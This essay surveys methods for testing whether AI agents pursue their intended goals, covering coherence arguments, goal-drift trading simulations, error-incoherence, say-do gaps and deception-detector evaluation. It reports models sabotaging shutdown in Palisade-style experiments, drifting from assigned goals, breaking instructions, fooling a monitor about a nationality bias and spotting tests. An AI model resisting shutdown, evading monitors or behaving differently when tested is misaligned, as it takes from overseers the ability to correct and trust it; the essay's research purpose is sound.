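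All this assumes that the AI wants what the tester thinks it wants. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has adopted a proxy, its own idea of a healthy patient. Without an assumption about how the proxy relates to real health, the tester can't infer anything about the AI's future choices from its past behaviour. If at least 90% of healthy patients also meet the proxy, whatever their treatment and blood pressure, then A can beat B by at most 0.64 by the AI's own standard, on a scale where the maximum is 1. This narrows the possibilities, but bounds of this form can never rule out an action, however closely the proxy tracks health when health is good. To do that, the tester would also need to know how often unhealthy patients meet the proxy.

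### Any behaviour fits some goal

In 2018 Rohin Shah argued that consistent behaviour over a long run does not show that an agent has a goal. Grace (2021) sets out his argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* before replying to it. For any agent, even one that only twitches, one can define a utility function that gives 1 whenever the agent does what it in fact does after a given history of the world, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises this function perfectly.

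A utility function that refers to an agent's whole history can account for any apparent inconsistency. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home may have wanted the trip. A shopper who reverses a preference between Monday and Tuesday may want one basket on Mondays and the other on Tuesdays. A longer record doesn't rule out such explanations, because the utility function can refer to all of it.

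The tester therefore has to restrict which goals a check covers. MacDermott and colleagues do this by scoring goals defined over variables that the tester chooses. For the vacuum cleaner, the tester might allow goals about the state of the floors and the amount of dust in the bag, but not goals about the exact sequence of turns. This restriction is an assumption about what the agent could want, and the test's reliability depends on whether it is right.

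Grace replies that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it can make some behaviour more likely. In her example, an assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week and upgrades to one with morning classes for $7. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Each step looks reasonable, but the assistant now pays $6 for less than it first had for $5. An observer can always invent a goal that fits these purchases. But if the assistant just wants a good membership at a low price, and weighs quality against price differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards. Both the assistant and its makers then have a reason to correct the inconsistency. Grace expects such corrections to produce agents that pursue ordinary goals more efficiently, and only rarely agents that care about an exact sequence of moves.

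The two positions are compatible. Shah shows that coherence does not logically imply a recognisable goal, while Grace's argument is about which agents are likely to exist. Her reply gives a tester some reason to treat bizarre goals as improbable, but no estimate of how improbable they are. She concedes that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and humans have remained incoherent for a very long time.

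### Strange goals or bad planning

Even if we consider only sensible goals, behaviour is ambiguous in another way. An agent that always buys the most expensive parts may want to spend money and be good at it, or it may want to save money and get every price comparison backwards. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that we cannot separate an agent's goals from its degree of rationality using only its behaviour and a preference for simple explanations.

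A short derivation shows the difficulty. Let a planner p be a rule that turns a goal R into a policy, so that p(R) = π. Now define a second planner q that does for any goal what p does for its opposite, so that q(R) = p(−R). Then

q(−R) = p(R) = π.

The agent may have goal R and planner p, or the opposite goal and planner q. Both explanations predict the same action in every environment, so changing the environment can't show which is correct. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help much either, because the second is only a couple of minus signs longer.

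This problem is worse than the usual one in inverse reinforcement learning, where, as Richens and colleagues note, the tester can determine the goal fully only from the optimal policies for several environments. More environments help there because the tester assumes that the agent plans well. If the tester also doesn't know how well the agent plans, more environments are not enough to determine the goal.

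The best reply is to assume that the agent has some competence and to look for separate evidence of it. In the theorems above, Richens and colleagues already assume a minimum success rate, and Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent chooses what it expects to be best. Everitt and colleagues' subtasks can provide separate evidence of competence, though an agent can hold back on those too. A tester who only wants to predict the agent's next action can ignore the ambiguity, since both explanations predict the same action. The ambiguity matters when developers improve the agent's planning, because a better planner with goal R would do the opposite of one with the opposite goal.

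### Coherent agents with arbitrary goals

Economists have long tested whether choices fit some goal from a restricted class. The rule against reversed choices in Afriat's theorem is called the generalised axiom of revealed preference, and the critical cost efficiency index is one measure of how badly a shopper breaks it. Suppose a purchasing agent spends $10 on basket X when Y would have cost $8, and later spends $10 on Y when X would have cost $9. These choices imply that it prefers each basket to the other. If the tester counts a basket as affordable only when it costs no more than a fraction e of the budget, the contradiction disappears once e falls below 0.9, so the index is 0.9. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

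Andrews also describes a test of beliefs and preferences together, based on a theorem by economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. The agent divides a budget among claims that each pay out in a different state, such as rain or sunshine, at prices that vary from round to round. The purchases satisfy the theorem's axiom if and only if a single set of probabilities and a single utility function for money that implies no taste for gambling can explain them all. Andrews found no published test of this kind on language models.

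These axioms are both necessary and sufficient for coherence, so if an agent passes, no further test of the same choices can show that it is irrational. But passing does not show that the agent has the intended goal. An agent that spends its whole budget with supplier A at every price satisfies Afriat's condition, since it behaves like a shopper who wants only A's parts. A finer test of coherence on the same purchases will not settle whether that agent is misaligned.

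Andrews's answer is to use coherence checks alongside other evidence. If an agent's choices pass, the tester can then examine the utility functions that would explain them, and there are usually many. To test for misalignment, the natural next step is to check whether the intended goal is one of them. The intended goal does not explain the choices of the agent that buys only from A, provided that the record includes orders for which another supplier offered the same parts for less. If the intended goal does explain an agent's choices, a rival goal may explain them too, and only a new intervention can distinguish between the two.

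## Telling misalignment from drift, error and ambiguity

If the purchasing agent keeps buying from supplier A after A becomes the more expensive one, it fails the check. A hidden preference for A would explain this, but so would more ordinary causes. The agent may have followed its instructions for months and then fallen into a habit. It may have misread a price, or taken "lowest cost" to include the trouble of switching suppliers. These problems need different fixes, so the tester has to find out which one caused the failure.

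### Drift over a long run

Goal drift is an agent's departure over time from its assigned goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it with a simulation in which a language model trades stocks for a fictional firm's portfolio. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the record, sets one of two goals, either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the agent invests in. Each stock suits only one of these goals. At each step, which represents one quarter of a year, the agent reads the new prices and then trades. News articles and emails from stakeholders push it towards the other goal, but none contains an order to switch.

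The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had the same goal and no pressure. If the agent puts a share φ_b of its available money into the right stocks in the baseline run, and φ_e under pressure, its drift score is

GD = max(0, φ_b − φ_e).

An agent that invests 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it scores 0.2. Because negative differences count as zero, random variation alone can produce a positive average. But if half the runs were better than the baseline and half were worse, the worse runs would have to fall short by 0.5 on average to produce an overall average of 0.25.

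Arike and colleagues tested four models released in 2024, over 30 steps and with 20 random seeds. When the prompt simply stated the goal, the models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 with the emissions goal. A more forceful prompt, with instructions to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other, significantly reduced drift in every model.

Subtracting the baseline removes any preference the agent had from the start. An agent that puts only 20% of its money into the right stocks, with or without pressure, scores zero. The score therefore measures drift, but it can't detect an agent that ignored its goal all along.

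Existing preferences may still affect how far an agent drifts, since the models gave up profit more readily than low emissions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports stronger evidence of this from three models. Coding agents broke instructions that conflicted with security or privacy more readily than instructions that protected either, and violations tended to become more frequent over time. This is hard to classify as purely drift or purely a misaligned preference, because the agents' preferences seem to affect which instructions they break, while a long run seems to make them more likely to act on those preferences. A tester could restart the agent with an empty record and the same instructions. If the behaviour disappears, the accumulated record was at least part of the cause.

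Newer models drift much less under the original pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested the profit goal on GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and two versions each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models barely drifted over 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o-mini still did. The scores can't be compared directly with those from 2025, because the 2026 study used an even more explicit prompt and a scoring method that lets an agent return to zero after a lapse.

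The newer models then took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the profit goal.

In a related experiment, GPT-4o-mini spent 32 steps pursuing a temporary goal of reducing emissions. Newer models took control ten steps after it should have returned to pursuing profit. Most of them put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the old green ones. A tester who looked only at new purchases would have missed the problem. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten steps.

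A failure of this kind depends heavily on what is in the agent's record, so a check that always starts from a clean record will miss it. The cause can also be unclear. When Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal halfway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The researchers could not tell whether the models overlooked the change or chose to ignore it.

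Literature searches found no rerun of the simulation on models newer than these, but *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) still describes drift as hard to detect in real time because it "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions".

### Random and repeated errors

An agent with the right goal can also fail by making mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the errors that recur on every attempt from those that vary between attempts. They use a standard result from statistics:

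error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average outcome and the right one, and variance measures how widely the outcomes scatter around their average.

Hägele and colleagues call the share of an agent's error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. For example, if an agent picks the wrong one of two options half the time, and a wrong choice counts as 1 and a right choice as 0, the average is 0.5 and the squared bias is 0.25. Every outcome is 0.5 away from the average, so the variance is also 0.25. Together they give the error rate of 0.5, so the error-incoherence is 50%. An agent that always picks the wrong option has an error-incoherence of zero.

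The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and multiple-choice questions about safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Model size had no uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were either as consistent as smaller ones or less so.

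Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026) replied in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, but that this is no reason to expect it not to pursue a harmful goal. In the two-option example, an agent that errs with probability p has a squared bias of p² and a variance of p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is 1 − p. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 99%, whatever caused the mistakes.

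The measure is more useful across many questions. Suppose a program fails one of ten tests on average. If it always fails the same test, its error-incoherence is zero. If it fails each test 10% of the time, its error-incoherence is 90%, although the error rate is the same. The most convincing result in the paper also compares cases with similar accuracy. Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half, and found that accuracy was about the same in both but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half.

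The step from this result to misalignment is much weaker. The tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that none of them meaningfully involved a badly specified training objective, so the experiments had little chance of revealing a wrong goal. They worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if the objective were badly specified. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues more generally that the experiments do not settle the conclusion, and *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

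A tester can still tell bias from variance by repeating a failed run. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts and found that the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging is impractical when actions have irreversible effects, but a tester can reset a simulation. If the purchasing agent chooses A only once in twenty identical runs, a slip is the most likely explanation.

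A repeated failure is harder to interpret. An agent that misreads the price list in the same way every time has a bias but is not misaligned, so a tester needs separate evidence of competence, such as the subtasks that Everitt and colleagues used. Misalignment can also add to the variance, as when an agent pursues the wrong goal in half of its runs.

### When words and choices disagree

A tester could ask the agent what it believes or wants and compare the answer with what it does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this for medical diagnosis in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate session, they gave it the same evidence and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

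If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about a patient, the model's decision should add nothing about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability of illness for each of 100 patients and diagnoses the condition in 20 of them. If 12 of those 20 turn out to be ill, compared with 18 of the other 80, the stated probabilities were accurate on average, but the model used information in its decisions that it left out of those probabilities.

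Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four sets of patients. All 16 combinations of model and patient set failed. The gap was small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, where knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 5–6% on average, compared with 15% for Llama. The models also mostly behaved as if their stated probabilities mattered, since only one of the 16 combinations clearly violated the rule that choices should shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises.

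The tester does not need to know the model's preferences, but the method assumes that they depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. If they could depend on every detail of the evidence, any decisions would fit some set of preferences. Shah raised the same difficulty about coherence.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked each model 23 questions about general principles, then tested each principle in several concrete scenarios. On average, the probability of following a principle changed by 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave a neutral answer to most of the general questions.

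Some of these changes may not be inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 said that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then declined to steer a car into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, but a person could reasonably accept the first trade and reject the second. In a more troubling case, the model chose an attractive partner over a richer one when its character was called Peter, but chose the richer one when the character was called Kate. It justified the second choice by compatibility and never mentioned gender. The questions were handwritten and few, so the averages are a rough guide at best. A model's account of its motives may also be wrong without any intention to mislead, so a mismatch between what it says and what it does is weak evidence of a hidden goal.

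### Unclear instructions

One apparent case of self-preservation depended mostly on how the researchers worded the task. Palisade Research, which studies risky AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reproduced the setting with Gemini 2.5 Pro and changed the instructions step by step.

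| Instructions and situation | Immediate compliance, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

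Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The team counted anything other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure, so the 93% of runs in which Gemini failed to comply include some where it just tried to submit its answers early rather than sabotaging the shutdown. In its written reasoning after the version with 84% compliance, whenever Gemini failed to comply, it was looking for a way to finish its task or save its progress. The clearest instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

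The experiment uses the same logic as the purchasing test. A drive for self-preservation should be strongest when the model expects to be replaced, but adding that expectation made no difference to its behaviour, whereas clarifying the instructions made a large difference. The team concludes that this setting provides little evidence of self-preservation, though it does not rule out a mild preference. A thousand runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

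Other wordings were less effective. Palisade's own clarified instructions did not completely eliminate resistance, either in Palisade's tests or when the DeepMind team tried them. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports that in more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, how often a model resisted depended on how strong and clear the instruction was and whether it was in the system prompt or the user's message.

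A commenter on the DeepMind post disputed the interpretation, arguing that the models had understood that shutdown would prevent them from reaching a goal, and that an explicit order merely outweighed this reasoning. The commenter argued that such an order would not stop a model from applying similar reasoning elsewhere, for example by reporting its user to the authorities. A reply from the DeepMind side distinguished between avoiding shutdown to finish a particular task and a general tendency to avoid it, and argued that the first is enough to explain the results. Both sides accept that the models acted to complete their task but disagree about how worrying this is, and more runs of the same experiment would not resolve that.

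### What a passed check shows

An agent may pass a consistency check because it pursues the wrong goal consistently, like the trader that put 20% of its money into the right stocks with or without pressure. It may also detect the test and behave differently outside it. The DeepMind team found that Gemini's output often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This happened in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply under the original instructions, and in 89% of the failures after the advance warning, which were fewer. These figures show that models can detect a possible test, but not that they change their behaviour as a result.

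An example with invented numbers shows how much it could matter if an agent recognises the test. Suppose that 95% of well-aligned agents pass a check and 20% of misaligned ones do. If a tester initially puts the probability of misalignment at 10%, a pass should lower it to about 2%. Now suppose that a misaligned agent recognises the test three times out of four and, when it does, passes as often as a well-aligned one. A pass then lowers the probability only to about 8%. Repeating the check may not help, because an agent that recognised it once will probably do so again.

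To replace the invented pass rates with measured ones, a tester needs agents whose true goals are already known. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why such cases are hard to find. The paper is about tools that detect whether a model is deliberately deceiving someone, but any test of an agent's goals faces much the same problem.

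A habit can be hard to tell from a plan. A dog may whine at the door and then play in the garden when its owner lets it out. It may have wanted its owner to believe that it needed the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. They find the same ambiguity in a model that learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model fooled the monitor by describing the other applicants more critically, but this could be a habit learned in training rather than a plan to conceal the bias.

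Role play causes similar confusion. In one benchmark scenario, a model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that everything was secure, but it also described its character's posture and facial expression, as if it were writing fiction. The answer may therefore have been part of a story rather than deception. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it insisted on this so firmly that they think it may have been sincere.

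Researchers can try to avoid these problems by training a chosen goal or belief into a model, but they then have to use the same uncertain methods to check that the training worked. When Højmark and colleagues' test misjudged one of their own trained models, for example, the cause could have been weak training, as they believed, or a flaw in the test. Only an independent way to establish the model's goal would show which it was.

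When a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive, the case can be clearly labelled as deception. But a test validated only on such cases might detect only the statement of intent. Smith and colleagues see some promise in agents that use tools, because an agent's actions can contradict its words more plainly than a second remark can. Such agents also work in more complicated settings, where a suspicious action has more innocent explanations.
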